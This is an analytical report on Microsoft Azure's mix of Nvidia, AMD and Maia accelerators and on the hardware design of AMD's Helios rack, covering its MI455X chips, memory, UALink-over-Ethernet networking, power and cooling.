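Helios changes the number of accelerators that can work as one machine. Its memory figures come from Techzine's *Microsoft Azure will use AMD Helios racks*.

| | ND MI300X v5 server | Helios rack |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in one scale-up group | 8 | 72 |
| Memory per accelerator | 192 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory in the group | 1.5 TB | 31 TB |
| Main processors | Intel Xeon | AMD EPYC Venice |
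| Network cards | Nvidia | AMD Pensando |

A Helios rack has about twenty times the memory of an ND MI300X v5 server, because it has nine times as many accelerators and each one has more memory. The files of Kimi K3 total 1.56 terabytes, which is slightly too large for the server's memory even with no room set aside for users' conversations. They would take up about 5% of a Helios rack's memory.

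Microsoft could already run a model of that size on MI300Xs by connecting several servers, but much of the traffic would then use the slower scale-out network. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has its experts spread evenly over 72 MI300Xs in nine servers. Each server holds one ninth of the experts, so if tokens use all the experts equally, about eight ninths of the data going to experts has to leave the server, at 50 gigabytes per second per accelerator. In Helios, all of that traffic stays on the rack's scale-up network.

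In the MI300X servers, Microsoft combined AMD's accelerators with Intel processors and Nvidia network cards, whereas in Helios AMD supplies all three. AMD therefore gets more revenue for each accelerator it sells, but it also has to deliver more parts on time and get them working together.

Customers with smaller models have less to gain from a larger group of connected accelerators. All three models AT&T used can fit on a single MI300X, and the price and availability of each accelerator matter more for such work than how many others it can connect to.

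## How does Microsoft divide its AI work between Nvidia, AMD and its own chips?

Microsoft runs AI models on Nvidia and AMD accelerators, on its own Maia chips, and on machines it leases from smaller cloud companies. It does not publish each one's share of the work, but Nvidia almost certainly has the largest share and AMD a small one. In October 2026, Microsoft announced that Maia would become the main inference system for its own products. Microsoft is installing Helios for inference too, so AMD's future in Azure depends partly on how well Maia does.

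### Nvidia and leased capacity

Azure rents out Nvidia's 72-GPU racks through two VM series, ND GB200 v6 and ND GB300 v6, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation will come next. In October 2025, Microsoft said it had built a cluster of more than 4,600 GB300 GPUs, or about 64 racks, for OpenAI. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's older Hopper accelerators in 2024, more than any other company.

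Customers can predict the performance of Azure's current Nvidia machines fairly precisely. Microsoft's *Azure VMs deliver inference performance in line with industry benchmarks* (2026) compares ND GB300 v6 with a benchmark at 91 settings and finds nearly the same speeds and response times. Microsoft ran the tests itself, but the reference results are public. Microsoft gave no performance figures for the AMD-based ND MI455X v7 series when it announced it.

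Microsoft also leases large blocks of accelerators from smaller companies, often called neoclouds. In September 2025, Nebius announced a contract worth $17.4 billion through 2031, and that November IREN announced a five-year contract worth $9.7 billion. Nscale agreed in October 2025 to supply about 200,000 GPUs, enough for nearly 2,800 racks. IREN and Nscale both named Nvidia's GB300 as the chip, so these leases increase Microsoft's reliance on Nvidia even though Microsoft does not buy the chips itself. Microsoft does not say how much of the leased capacity is already working.

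### Maia, Microsoft's own accelerator

Microsoft introduced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in 2023 and its second, Maia 200, in January 2026. Microsoft (2026) rates Maia 200 at more than 10 quadrillion operations per second in FP4 and half that in FP8. The first Maia 200 chips went to data centers in Iowa, with the Phoenix area next, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026). Nadella said on Microsoft's earnings call that by July the chips were running OpenAI's models and Microsoft's MAI models. He said Maia 200 "continues to scale" but did not say how many chips were in use.

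Maia 300, which Microsoft unveiled on 12 October 2026, is due to enter production use in 2027. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* that each chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM4, as much as Nvidia's Rubin, but about 20% less memory bandwidth. To make up for this, Microsoft designed the chip to keep data in fast memory on the processor where possible. When a calculation needs the HBM, the chip uses the nearest stack.

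A Maia 300 rack holds 96 accelerators and draws up to 167 kilowatts, according to Frontier's *Microsoft Maia 300 Shifts AI Competition to Integrated Inference* (2026). Microsoft plans to connect the racks in groups of 128, or 12,288 accelerators each, and to expand Maia to "multi-gigawatt" scale, starting in 2027. One gigawatt would power about 6,000 racks, or 575,000 accelerators, before allowing for cooling and the building's other needs. Two gigawatts would mean around a million accelerators. Microsoft added a gigawatt of data center capacity of all kinds in the June quarter of 2026, so the plan is large but not out of proportion to its growth.

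Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon*, reports that Maia chips will handle most of the AI work behind Copilot and Microsoft's other products. The commitment applies to the whole Maia family and has no published deadline. It does not cover the accelerators that outside customers rent. Frontier reports that, for now, Microsoft intends to use Maia for services it operates itself. A business can pay for an OpenAI model that runs on Maia, but it cannot rent a Maia machine and install its own software.

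### Buying more because capacity is short

The best-documented reason for using several suppliers is that Microsoft cannot get enough capacity. In October 2025, it expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*). After June, Hood told investors that demand still exceeded supply. Azure's revenue grew 43% in that quarter, faster than Microsoft had forecast, which Hood attributed partly to new capacity that arrived early and sold quickly.

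Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said at a conference in Turin in October 2025 that the company would consider any chip that helped meet demand. He said Microsoft had found it almost impossible to build capacity fast enough since the launch of ChatGPT.

Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets such as GPUs and CPUs rose from about $17 billion in the quarter to September 2025 to roughly $27 billion in the quarter to June 2026. According to CIO Dive, total capital expenditure in the earlier quarter was nearly $35 billion, and roughly half went on these assets. Part of the increase came from higher component prices, so the number of chips grew by less than spending did.

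Hood forecast capital expenditure of more than $50 billion for the following quarter and about $175 billion for calendar 2026. The annual figure is lower than it would have been under Microsoft's earlier accounting because, from July 2026, more of its data center leases count as operating leases, which Microsoft leaves out of capital expenditure. Hood said the underlying investment plan had not changed.

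If AMD and Nvidia had both sold all their 2026 output in advance, as Prickett Morgan wrote, a company that bought from both could reserve a share of each one's production. That is a good reason to order Helios even if Microsoft thinks Nvidia's rack is better. But a second supplier only partly protects Microsoft from delays, because AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft all depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their chips, and Helios, Vera Rubin and Maia 300 all need HBM4 memory. If TSMC or the memory makers fall behind, all three could be late.

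### Bargaining over price

The evidence that price was a motive for the AMD deal is indirect. A customer with an alternative supplier can usually negotiate a better price, but Microsoft does not publish what it pays for accelerators, and neither company mentioned bargaining power in its July text.

Scott said in Turin that Microsoft was not attached to any particular chip, and that Nvidia had for years offered the best performance for the price. This suggests that Microsoft would move work to a cheaper chip if it were good enough. On the July call, Nadella said Maia 200 delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in Microsoft's fleet. At that ratio, the same work costs about 23% less on Maia, and another supplier would have to cut the total cost of running its system by that much to match it, at least for the models Maia runs well.

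Nadella did not name the models or the hardware he was comparing Maia with. The hardware cannot have been Helios, because AMD had not yet shipped it. His figure is therefore some evidence that Maia gives Microsoft leverage over Nvidia, but it does not show whether Maia is cheaper to use than Helios.

Microsoft's leverage over Nvidia also depends on whether chips are scarce. Nvidia would lose little if Microsoft bought elsewhere while other customers were waiting for the same chips. The threat to do so would matter more once supply caught up with demand. It would also be more credible if AMD's racks were already working in Azure by then, since Microsoft would not need a year or more to introduce them.

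### Matching the chip to the work

In his July post for Microsoft, Guthrie wrote that AI workloads were growing "faster than any single infrastructure approach can support" and that this created a need for more specialized equipment. Kishan (2026), who runs Azure's computing business, repeated the idea at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November, writing in *Ignite 2026* that AI needs "infrastructure matched to each stage of the workload". He was mostly discussing how accelerators and CPUs complement each other, which doesn't do much to explain why Azure needs accelerators from both AMD and Nvidia.

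The newest racks do differ in memory.

| Rack | Accelerators | Memory per accelerator | Memory per rack | Position in Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 279 GB | 20 TB | Customers can rent it |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 288 GB | 21 TB | Microsoft announced deployment in July 2026 |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 432 GB | 31 TB | First racks running by November 2026 |
| Microsoft Maia 300 | 96 | 288 GB | 28 TB | Due in 2027, for Microsoft's own services |

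Each Helios accelerator has 50% more memory than one in Vera Rubin or Maia 300. That should suit models that keep very long texts in their key-value cache, but Microsoft has not said it chose Helios for them. The uses Guthrie listed for ND MI455X v7 cover much of what any large language model does.

Differences in workload better explain why Microsoft uses both Maia and GPUs than why it buys GPUs from two companies. Microsoft built Maia specifically for inference. It needs GPUs to train large models and to serve customers who want to install their own software. Microsoft also designs its MAI models and its chips together, and Nadella said in July that this gave 40% better performance per watt when those models ran on Maia 200.

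Some of the demand for a range of chips comes from customers. Guthrie called customer choice "a core design principle" of Azure. If Azure didn't offer AMD's accelerators, a company that had already adapted its software to them would have to use Oracle or a smaller cloud.

### Getting more from limited power

Microsoft needs data centers that can power and cool its accelerators. Around the start of November 2025, Nadella said in a podcast interview that electricity and finished data centers were a bigger problem for Microsoft than the supply of chips. He said the company could end up with chips in storage that it had nowhere to plug in.

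Microsoft opened 31 data centers in the June quarter of 2026, and Nadella said it was on track to roughly double its capacity in two years. In its largest regions, it had also nearly halved the time between receiving new GPUs and putting them into use. The shift in spending towards chips is consistent with Microsoft having more buildings ready to fill, though higher chip prices could also explain part of it.

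When power is the limit, the best chip is the one that produces the most tokens per watt. Microsoft expects Maia 300 to produce 40% more tokens per watt than "leading GPU-based systems", so the same number of tokens would need about 29% less power. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned the claim. Frontier, citing an analysis by TechTarget, notes that Microsoft did not fully disclose the models, response times or other assumptions behind its comparisons. Response times matter because a rack can usually produce more tokens in total if each user accepts a slower answer. Microsoft also has not named the GPU systems, so the figure may not apply to Helios.

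Microsoft says a Maia 300 rack can produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack, with more than 2.5 times the performance per watt. If both figures describe the same work, the new rack uses up to 2.8 times as much power. A data center that already uses all its available power would therefore produce about 2.5 times as many tokens after replacing its Maia 200 chips, not seven times as many.

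Limited power gives Microsoft a reason to install the most efficient system everywhere instead of a mix. It helps AMD only if Helios is more efficient than the alternatives, or if Microsoft cannot get enough of those alternatives. The chip shortage therefore explains the AMD order better than the power shortage does.

### What variety costs

Azure uses at least seven kinds of accelerator: Nvidia's A100, H100, GB200 and GB300, AMD's MI300X and MI455X, and Microsoft's own Maia 200. Engineers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, AMD's with ROCm, and Maia with Microsoft's development kit. The kit works with PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, and includes a compiler and ready-made routines, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence*. Tools such as PyTorch let much of a model's code stay the same across chips, but engineers still have to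 tune the parts that determine its speed for each one.

They then have to test the result. For ND GB200 v6 alone, Microsoft made 264 comparisons between its VMs and servers without virtualization. The tests covered three models, one in both FP4 and FP8 and the others in a single number format, with short and long prompts and answers. A new accelerator needs tests like these from the start, and each important new model adds more. This work can be worthwhile for a model with millions of users but may not be for one with little traffic, so Microsoft has reason to run less popular models on only one or two kinds of chip.

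The physical equipment also differs. Helios uses an extra-wide rack, while Maia 200 relies on a liquid-cooling unit that Microsoft designed. Each system needs its own spare trays, cables and cooling parts, and technicians trained to replace them. Microsoft gives no figures for these costs. They should matter less in a data center with hundreds of identical racks than in one with a few of each type, so Microsoft will probably concentrate each system in a limited number of sites.

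The largest drawback of using several kinds of chips may be idle capacity. Suppose a data center has 50 Maia racks and 50 Nvidia racks of equal speed. If Copilot needs only 40 Maia racks while outside customers want 60 Nvidia racks, ten Maia racks sit idle and some customers have to wait. With 100 Nvidia racks, Microsoft could serve everyone. An AMD rack is more flexible than a Maia rack because Microsoft can rent it out or use it for its own products, but many customers' programs are still written for Nvidia GPUs.

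Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, have both stressed the importance of avoiding this problem. In October 2025, Nadella said that a "fungible" fleet, one that can switch between customers and tasks, was key to the AI race, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He also said that each time Microsoft turned down some business, he felt better the next day. Hood told investors in July 2026 that Azure's infrastructure was "pretty fungible" because it could run whatever model customers wanted.

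When customers pay by the token, Microsoft can move a model from Nvidia chips to AMD or Maia chips without asking them, provided its engineers have already prepared the model for both. A customer who rents a VM and installs software on it has to do that preparation themselves. The more customers choose finished services, the less it costs Microsoft to own different kinds of chips.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

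A few AI companies account for a large part of the demand. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services under a new agreement with Microsoft. That commitment helped increase Microsoft's backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, which grew 84% in the year to June 2026, to $678 billion. Excluding OpenAI, the backlog grew only 25%.

Frontier model companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accounted for a little over 10% of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue that year, or a little over $21 billion. Their share of Azure's accelerators is probably much higher, because Microsoft's cloud revenue includes products such as Office subscriptions that need far less computing.

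OpenAI also influences Microsoft's chips. Microsoft expected its Maia 200 chip in mid-2025. HotHardware, citing The Information, reports that it slipped into 2026 because of design changes requested by OpenAI, instability in simulations and staff turnover.

In return, Microsoft can use OpenAI's own chip designs. OpenAI is developing an accelerator with the chip company Broadcom. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Nadella said Microsoft had access to all of this work and that its agreement excluded only OpenAI's consumer hardware. He said Microsoft would first build OpenAI's systems for OpenAI and then extend the designs for its own use. These rights could help Microsoft improve later generations of Maia or give it another chip to install, but it would still have to reserve manufacturing capacity from TSMC.

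In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity and to contract for up to a gigawatt more, initially on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, such as the GB300, and on Vera Rubin. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft cannot use the Nvidia racks it sets aside for Anthropic to run Copilot or serve other customers. Helios racks could take on some of that work, even if Anthropic never uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also ordered AMD accelerators directly, but those orders do not show which chips the two companies will use in Azure.

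### A lasting second supplier or a bridge to Maia?

Microsoft may intend AMD to be a permanent alternative to Nvidia, or it may need AMD's racks mainly until it can produce its own Maia chips in volume.

The timing is consistent with Microsoft using Helios as a stopgap until Maia 300 is ready, since AMD was to begin shipping Helios in the second half of 2026 and Maia 300 follows in 2027. Both are for inference, and Microsoft has said it wants Maia to be the main system for its own products. When asked in Turin whether Microsoft planned to rely mainly on its own chips in the long term, Scott said yes. *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip* (Kanchwala, 2026) presents the chip as an attempt to reduce dependence on AMD as well as Nvidia. Microsoft also does not feel obliged to buy every AMD generation, since Azure seems never to have rented out the MI325X or MI355X.

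ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator* reports that Microsoft means Maia to supplement AMD's and Nvidia's chips rather than replace them. As long as Microsoft keeps Maia for its own services, Maia cannot replace the AMD machines that customers rent directly. Microsoft is also giving Helios its own VM series, ND MI455X v7, and connecting AMD's chips to Azure Boost. That would be a lot of engineering for racks Microsoft expected to need for only a year or two, though a shortage might justify it. Once Azure customers have adapted their software to the new series, Microsoft will be reluctant to withdraw it. Microsoft was still offering the MI300X two and a half years after launch.

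Microsoft is more likely to keep using Helios for the computing it rents to customers than for Copilot and its other products. How much business AMD keeps would then depend largely on how Microsoft divides the racks between the two.

Maia's progress will be an early test of whether AMD is only a stopgap until Microsoft's own chips are ready. If Maia 300 arrives on time and Microsoft moves Copilot onto it without ordering AMD's next generation, the MI500 series, AMD will look like a stopgap. The case would be stronger still if Microsoft began renting Maia to outside customers, because Maia would then compete for AMD's remaining role. A delay to Maia 300 would probably bring AMD more orders, but these would be poor evidence of a lasting partnership, since Microsoft would also need more chips from a stopgap supplier if its own were late.

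An order for the MI500 series placed while Maia 300 was already running in large numbers would be better evidence that AMD is a lasting second supplier. Wide availability of ND MI455X v7 across Azure's regions would also suggest this, as would Microsoft still using Helios for its own products in 2028. The length of the contract and any minimum purchases would help settle the question sooner, but neither is public.

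## How does a Helios rack work?

A Helios rack holds 24 trays. Eighteen contain accelerators and processors, and six contain the switches that connect them. AMD lets customers alter the design, so Azure's racks may differ in some parts from AMD's own version. Most of AMD's figures are theoretical peaks, and the few measured speeds also come from AMD.

### The MI455X accelerator

The MI455X, which AMD launched on 23 July 2026, is a package of twelve small chips, or chiplets, and twelve stacks of memory. xpu.pub (2026) identifies three kinds of chiplet, all of which TSMC makes.

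| Chiplet | Number | What it does | TSMC process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator complex die | 8 | Arithmetic | N2 (2-nanometer) |
| Fabric and cache die | 2 | Connects the arithmetic chiplets to each other and to the memory | N3P (3-nanometer) |
| I/O die | 2 | Connects the package to the processor, network cards and other accelerators | N3P (3-nanometer) |

AMD uses N2, the newer process, only for the arithmetic chiplets because the others gain little from denser circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. Small chiplets also reduce waste, since a manufacturing flaw spoils only one of them. Each arithmetic chiplet has 34 computing units, of which AMD switches on 32 and leaves two as spares.

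TSMC bonds four arithmetic chiplets to the top of each fabric and cache die. It then uses a packaging technique called CoWoS-L to join the two stacks to each other, to the I/O dies and to the memory. The finished package has 320 billion transistors and is the largest chip anyone has built with that technique, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*.

AMD calls the architecture of the MI455X CDNA 5 and its computing units work group processors. The chip has 256 of them. The older MI355X had 256 units too, so the extra speed comes from each unit doing more at every tick of the chip's clock. The specifications in Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* (2026) are enough to work out AMD's headline figure:

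1. Each unit has four matrix engines. In FP4, each engine can do 8,192 multiplications and 8,192 additions per tick, which makes 65,536 operations per unit.
2. The 256 units together do about 16.8 million operations per tick.
3. At 2.4 billion ticks per second, the total is about 40 quadrillion operations per second, or 40 petaflops.

The MI455X reaches about 20 petaflops in FP8, half its FP4 rate. Both rates are four times those of the MI355X. In 16-bit formats it reaches 5 petaflops, twice the MI355X's rate, so customers who keep their models at 16 bits get a much smaller improvement.

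StorageReview reports that AMD said at the launch it had measured 20 petaflops in FP4, half the theoretical peak. The test used the matrix shape that suits the chip best, so ordinary workloads will probably get less. But AMD ran it with early software on a new chip, and better software could raise the result.

Several changes in CDNA 5 are meant to keep the units busy. The units now process calculations in groups of 32 instead of 64. When some calculations in a group need different instructions from the rest, the others have to wait, so smaller groups leave fewer waiting. The chip can also fetch a block of parameters once and deliver it to several units working on the same matrix. AMD says this gets up to four times as much data to the units, though Chips and Cheese points out that the memory itself is no faster.

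Each fabric and cache die also has 96 megabytes of cache, a small, fast memory for data the units will need again soon. A unit can use only the cache in its own half of the package. The two caches together hold 192 megabytes, a tiny fraction of a large language model, so the speed of the main memory still matters a great deal.

### 432 gigabytes of memory

Each of the twelve HBM4 stacks holds 36 gigabytes, for a total of 432. A stack has 2,048 data connections, and each carries about 7.6 billion bits per second, so the twelve stacks together deliver about 187 trillion bits, or 23.3 terabytes, per second.

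AMD originally planned slower memory. An earlier AMD brochure gives a bandwidth of 19.6 terabytes per second for each accelerator, and that figure still appears in older articles. The final bandwidth is about 19% higher. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026) describes this as the biggest change from AMD's first projections, which were otherwise close.

For inference, the faster memory may help more than the faster arithmetic. At 16 bits per parameter, reading all of Llama 3 70B's parameters once would take about 6 milliseconds, compared with 26 on the MI300X accelerators that Azure already has. That would raise the limit for a single conversation from about 38 tokens per second to about 166. AMD also gets closer to the theoretical peak in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. It measured 20 terabytes per second, or 86% of the peak, in one step of text generation.

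### From tray to rack

Each compute tray holds four MI455X accelerators and one EPYC Venice processor. In AMD's version, the processor has 96 cores and a terabyte of ordinary server memory. It schedules the accelerators' work, prepares data and runs software that does not suit an accelerator. The tray also has network cards and room for five solid-state drives.

The processor has a separate link to each accelerator, and each link carries 128 gigabytes per second in each direction. The processor can use the link to read and write the accelerator's memory, and the hardware keeps the two chips' copies of shared data consistent. AMD expects this to help with key-value caches, because part of a long conversation's cache can stay in server memory when the accelerator runs short of space. The link is much slower than HBM, so server memory suits data the accelerator does not need for every token.

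Eighteen trays of four make 72 accelerators. The totals that AMD advertises for the rack come from multiplying one accelerator's specifications by 72.

| | One accelerator | 72 accelerators | AMD's rounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 432 GB | 31,104 GB | 31 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1,678 TB/s | 1.7 PB/s |
| FP4 arithmetic | 40.26 petaflops | 2,899 petaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
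| FP8 arithmetic | 20.13 petaflops | 1,449 petaflops | 1.4 exaflops |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 259 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth, both directions | 0.6 TB/s | 43 TB/s | 43 TB/s |

A model can come close to these totals only if its developers divide the work well. The rack reaches 1.7 petabytes per second when every accelerator reads from its own memory. An accelerator can also read another's memory, but at no more than 1.8 terabytes per second, about a thirteenth of the local speed.

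Every accelerator is equally easy to reach from every other, but developers still have to keep most of the data an accelerator uses in that accelerator's own memory. This qualifies a claim made at the launch by Mark Chubb, an AMD vice president, that software "no longer has to optimize for network locality" (Techzine, *Helios*, 2026).

### How one accelerator reaches another

The scale-up network joins the 18 trays into one machine by letting each accelerator read and write the others' memory directly. It is based on UALink, an open standard for links between accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *UALink* calls the standard "the ecosystem answer to NVLink", Nvidia's own technology.

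AMD's earlier servers had no switches between accelerators. Each of the eight MI355Xs in a server had seven direct links, one to each of the others. That wiring is simple, but two accelerators can exchange data only as fast as the single link between them allows, even if the other six are idle. It also does not scale well, because each accelerator in a group of 72 would need 71 links.

Each accelerator in a Helios rack has 36 links, three to each of the rack's 12 switches, which are housed two to a tray. Every switch therefore connects to all 72 accelerators, so a message between any two of them needs to pass through only one switch. ServeTheHome explains that even accelerators in the same tray communicate this way.

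Suppose a program has to copy a large block of data from accelerator A to accelerator B:

1. The program gives the request to A's transfer hardware. It does not need to know how the network is laid out.
2. The hardware splits the block into pieces and spreads them over A's links, avoiding any that are congested.
3. Circuits beside each link pack the pieces into Ethernet packets addressed to B. Fuller packets use the link more efficiently, while smaller ones can leave sooner.
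4. Each switch looks up B's address in a fixed table and forwards the packets it receives.
5. B's circuits unpack the data and place it in B's memory. If a packet is lost on the way, the sender transmits it again.

One link carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second in each direction. With 36 links, an accelerator can send 1.8 terabytes per second and receive as much at the same time. AMD adds the two directions to get 3.6 terabytes per second, and 72 accelerators at that rate give the 260 terabytes per second in its advertising. The equivalent one-way figure for a GPU in Nvidia's GB300 racks is 900 gigabytes per second. The AMD accelerator's 1.8 terabytes per second matches what a late-2026 system needs to split matrices between chips, according to the Hot Chips tutorial.

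AMD had measured 3.2 terabytes per second by the launch, or 89% of the peak.

The switches are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chips, which cloud companies also use in their ordinary data center networks. Each chip has 512 lanes that run at 200 gigabits per second. Helios uses two lanes per link, so the 216 links to each switch take up 432 lanes.

Copper cables carry all of this traffic. Each link needs two pairs of wires for each direction, so the whole network has more than 10,000 pairs. AMD packs them into four large cartridges at the back of the rack. The trays plug into the cartridges when a technician slides the trays in.

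### Does Ethernet slow it down?

AMD sends UALink traffic through Ethernet switches, an arrangement it calls UALink over Ethernet (UALoE). UALink has its own kind of switch, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* reported in January 2026 that Helios might use such switches if Astera Labs, Xconn or another supplier delivered them in the second half of the year. According to ServeTheHome, they were not available in time, so AMD used Ethernet switches that were already on the market.

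Shilov (2026), in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, warned that Ethernet could add delay and overhead and make performance less predictable. Ethernet has to connect all kinds of equipment over networks of any size, so its packets and switches do some work that a link between two accelerators does not need.

AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) emphasizes that every message passes through only one switch, which keeps delays short and makes congestion easier to manage. AMD also simplified the accelerator's Ethernet circuits, because they only have to handle memory traffic over short cables. Other companies also run accelerator traffic over Ethernet. Broadcom (2026) lists UALoE as one of several ways to do this, including one from Meta.

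These are good reasons to expect a short and steady delay, but they do not show that the delay is as short as on a native UALink network. AMD gives no figure for it in its post or in its white paper on the design. The measured 3.2 terabytes per second shows that Ethernet reduces bandwidth only slightly, but a high-bandwidth network can still be slow to deliver the first piece of data.

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the service needs to generate tokens. For example, if a model has 100 layers and needs two exchanges between accelerators in each layer, an extra half a microsecond per exchange would add 0.1 milliseconds to every token. If a token takes 5 milliseconds to generate, that is a 2% slowdown, which few users would notice. If the operator wants a token every millisecond, it is 10%. Shilov's objection therefore matters most for services that promise each user very fast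 answers, and less for those that serve many users at once at moderate speed.

### What happens when a part fails

With thousands of connections in every rack, failures will be routine. When a link or switch stops working, the hardware moves its traffic to the remaining ones. AMD gives the loss of bandwidth in three cases, and each follows from the wiring:

| What fails | Share of an accelerator's links lost | Loss of bandwidth |
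|---|---|---|
| One link | 1 of 36 | About 3% for that accelerator |
| One switch | 3 of 36 | About 8% for every accelerator |
| One switch tray | 6 of 36 | About 17% for every accelerator |

AMD says the job continues after a short pause in all three cases. The management software takes about a second to rebalance the traffic after a single link fails. So far only AMD has described this behavior, and it still needs to be confirmed in daily use.

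A failed compute tray is more serious, because the data in its four accelerators' memory is lost. A training job then has to restart from its last saved copy. To limit the damage, an operator can divide the rack into "virtual pods", each made up of one or more of its 18 trays. A failure stops only the pod it occurs in. The network hardware also prevents one pod from reading another's memory, so different customers can share a rack.

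Smaller pods are safer but can only hold smaller models. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. An operator could run it on a pod of 16 trays and keep the other two trays for small models or as spares. Each accelerator can also be split into eight even smaller parts with 54 gigabytes of memory each, so a rack could have up to 576 separate tenants.

Technicians can replace a compute or switch tray while the rest of the rack is running, without draining the coolant.

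### Connecting racks together

For traffic between racks, AMD's design gives each accelerator up to three 800-gigabit-per-second Vulcano network cards from its Pensando range. With three cards, an accelerator can send 300 gigabytes per second, a sixth of what it can send within the rack. A full rack has 216 cards. They plug into the accelerators instead of the processor, so data can leave the rack without passing through the processor.

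Accelerators in the same rack can treat each other's memory as their own, but those in different racks have to send messages over this scale-out network. The network cards can write the contents of a message straight into the receiving accelerator's memory.

A customer can save money by fitting two cards per accelerator instead of three. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) says the third card shortens AI jobs by up to 13%, based on a simulation of 8,000 MI455Xs training a very large model. Inference on a model that fits in one rack sends much less data between racks, so Microsoft may gain less from a third card.

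AMD also says Vulcano can cut the cost of network switching by up to 33%, but its own estimates show a saving of 25%. For a cluster of 32,000 accelerators, AMD estimates $93 million with Vulcano and $124 million with a competitor's cards. It appears to have divided the $31 million difference by the smaller total instead of the larger one. AMD's total for the competitor also includes only $60 million for 1,500 switches, which would cost about $119 million at the price AMD lists.

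A third network links each tray to the rest of the data center through an AMD Salina data processing unit. All three networks use Ethernet, according to Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet*.

### Size, weight, power and cooling

Helios uses a double-width rack format called Open Rack Wide and does not fit a standard 19-inch rack. Meta submitted the format to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs. AMD worked with Meta on the format and is the first company to adopt it. The cabinet is 1.2 meters wide and 1.3 meters deep, with about 2.1 meters of height for equipment. The 24 trays fill a little over half of that height, and power supplies and management equipment take up part of the rest.

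The 18 compute trays weigh 77 kilograms each, or almost 1.4 tonnes in total, not counting the switch trays, power supplies, cables and cabinet. The wide base spreads this weight over more floor. Pushing in a switch tray takes 690 pounds of force, about the weight of 313 kilograms, because so many connectors have to meet at once. Long levers on the front of the tray let a person push it in by hand.

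A Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, depending on the workload, according to StorageReview. AMD (2026) lists a maximum of 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator, so the rack's 72 accelerators can draw up to 180 kilowatts. Most of the rest goes to processors, switches, network cards and losses in power conversion. One gigawatt would supply about 4,100 racks, or 294,000 accelerators, not counting the power needed for cooling equipment and the building.

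A metal bar at the back of the rack distributes the power at about 50 volts. At that voltage, 245 kilowatts requires a current of 4,900 amperes, which heats the bar so much that it needs liquid cooling as well.

Liquid carries away about 89% of the rack's heat. The rest, up to 27 kilowatts, goes into the room's air, so the data center still needs air conditioning. About 385 liters of coolant flow through the rack every minute. If the coolant absorbs heat about as well as water does, it leaves roughly 8 degrees Celsius warmer than it came in.

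These requirements rule out many older data centers. An operator needs strong floors, liquid cooling, enough power for each rack, and aisles and doors wide enough for a double-width cabinet.

### Who builds the racks

AMD had little experience of building complete racks, so it bought ZT Systems, which designed and manufactured servers for large cloud companies, for $4.9 billion. The purchase closed in March 2025. Two months later AMD agreed to sell ZT's factories to Sanmina, an American contract manufacturer, for $3 billion, according to CRN's *AMD To Sell ZT Systems’ Server Manufacturing Unit To Sanmina For $3B*. AMD (2025) disclosed that up to $450 million of that price depended on later conditions. The sale closed that October.

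AMD kept ZT's design engineers and the teams that help customers install new systems. In effect, it paid $1.9 billion to $2.4 billion for them. Chubb, who came from ZT, told Techzine that ZT had brought a practical understanding of how people handle such heavy and delicate equipment.

AMD had planned to sell the factories from the start. It wants server makers to build and sell Helios, and keeping the factories would have made it their competitor.

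Sanmina is now AMD's "preferred" partner for introducing new products, which means it builds and tests the first units and prepares for mass production. Other companies can build Helios too. HPE sells its own version, with a switch that its Juniper business developed with Broadcom, according to Converge Digest's *AMD and HPE Team on Open Rack-Scale Helios Architecture*.

### What "open" means

AMD describes Helios as open "at every layer". This partly means that anyone can read the specifications of the rack format, the compact number formats and the Ethernet technology, and that AMD publishes the source code of most of its ROCm software. It also means that companies can choose how they get Helios. According to an AMD brochure, manufacturers can build their own versions, cloud companies can adapt the design to their data centers, and other customers can buy a finished rack.

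Customers can customize a Helios rack by choosing a Venice processor with up to 256 cores, adding more server memory or installing their own management software. ServeTheHome saw a version of the tray with standard slots for other companies' network cards, such as Broadcom's. Meta has gone further and made a rack with a different power system and network, according to TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree*.

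The most important parts still have only one source.

- The accelerators come only from AMD, and AMD depends on TSMC to make them. One rack needs 576 of the 2-nanometer arithmetic chiplets. AMD's Venice processors use the same process, so the two products compete for TSMC's capacity, as Techzine points out.
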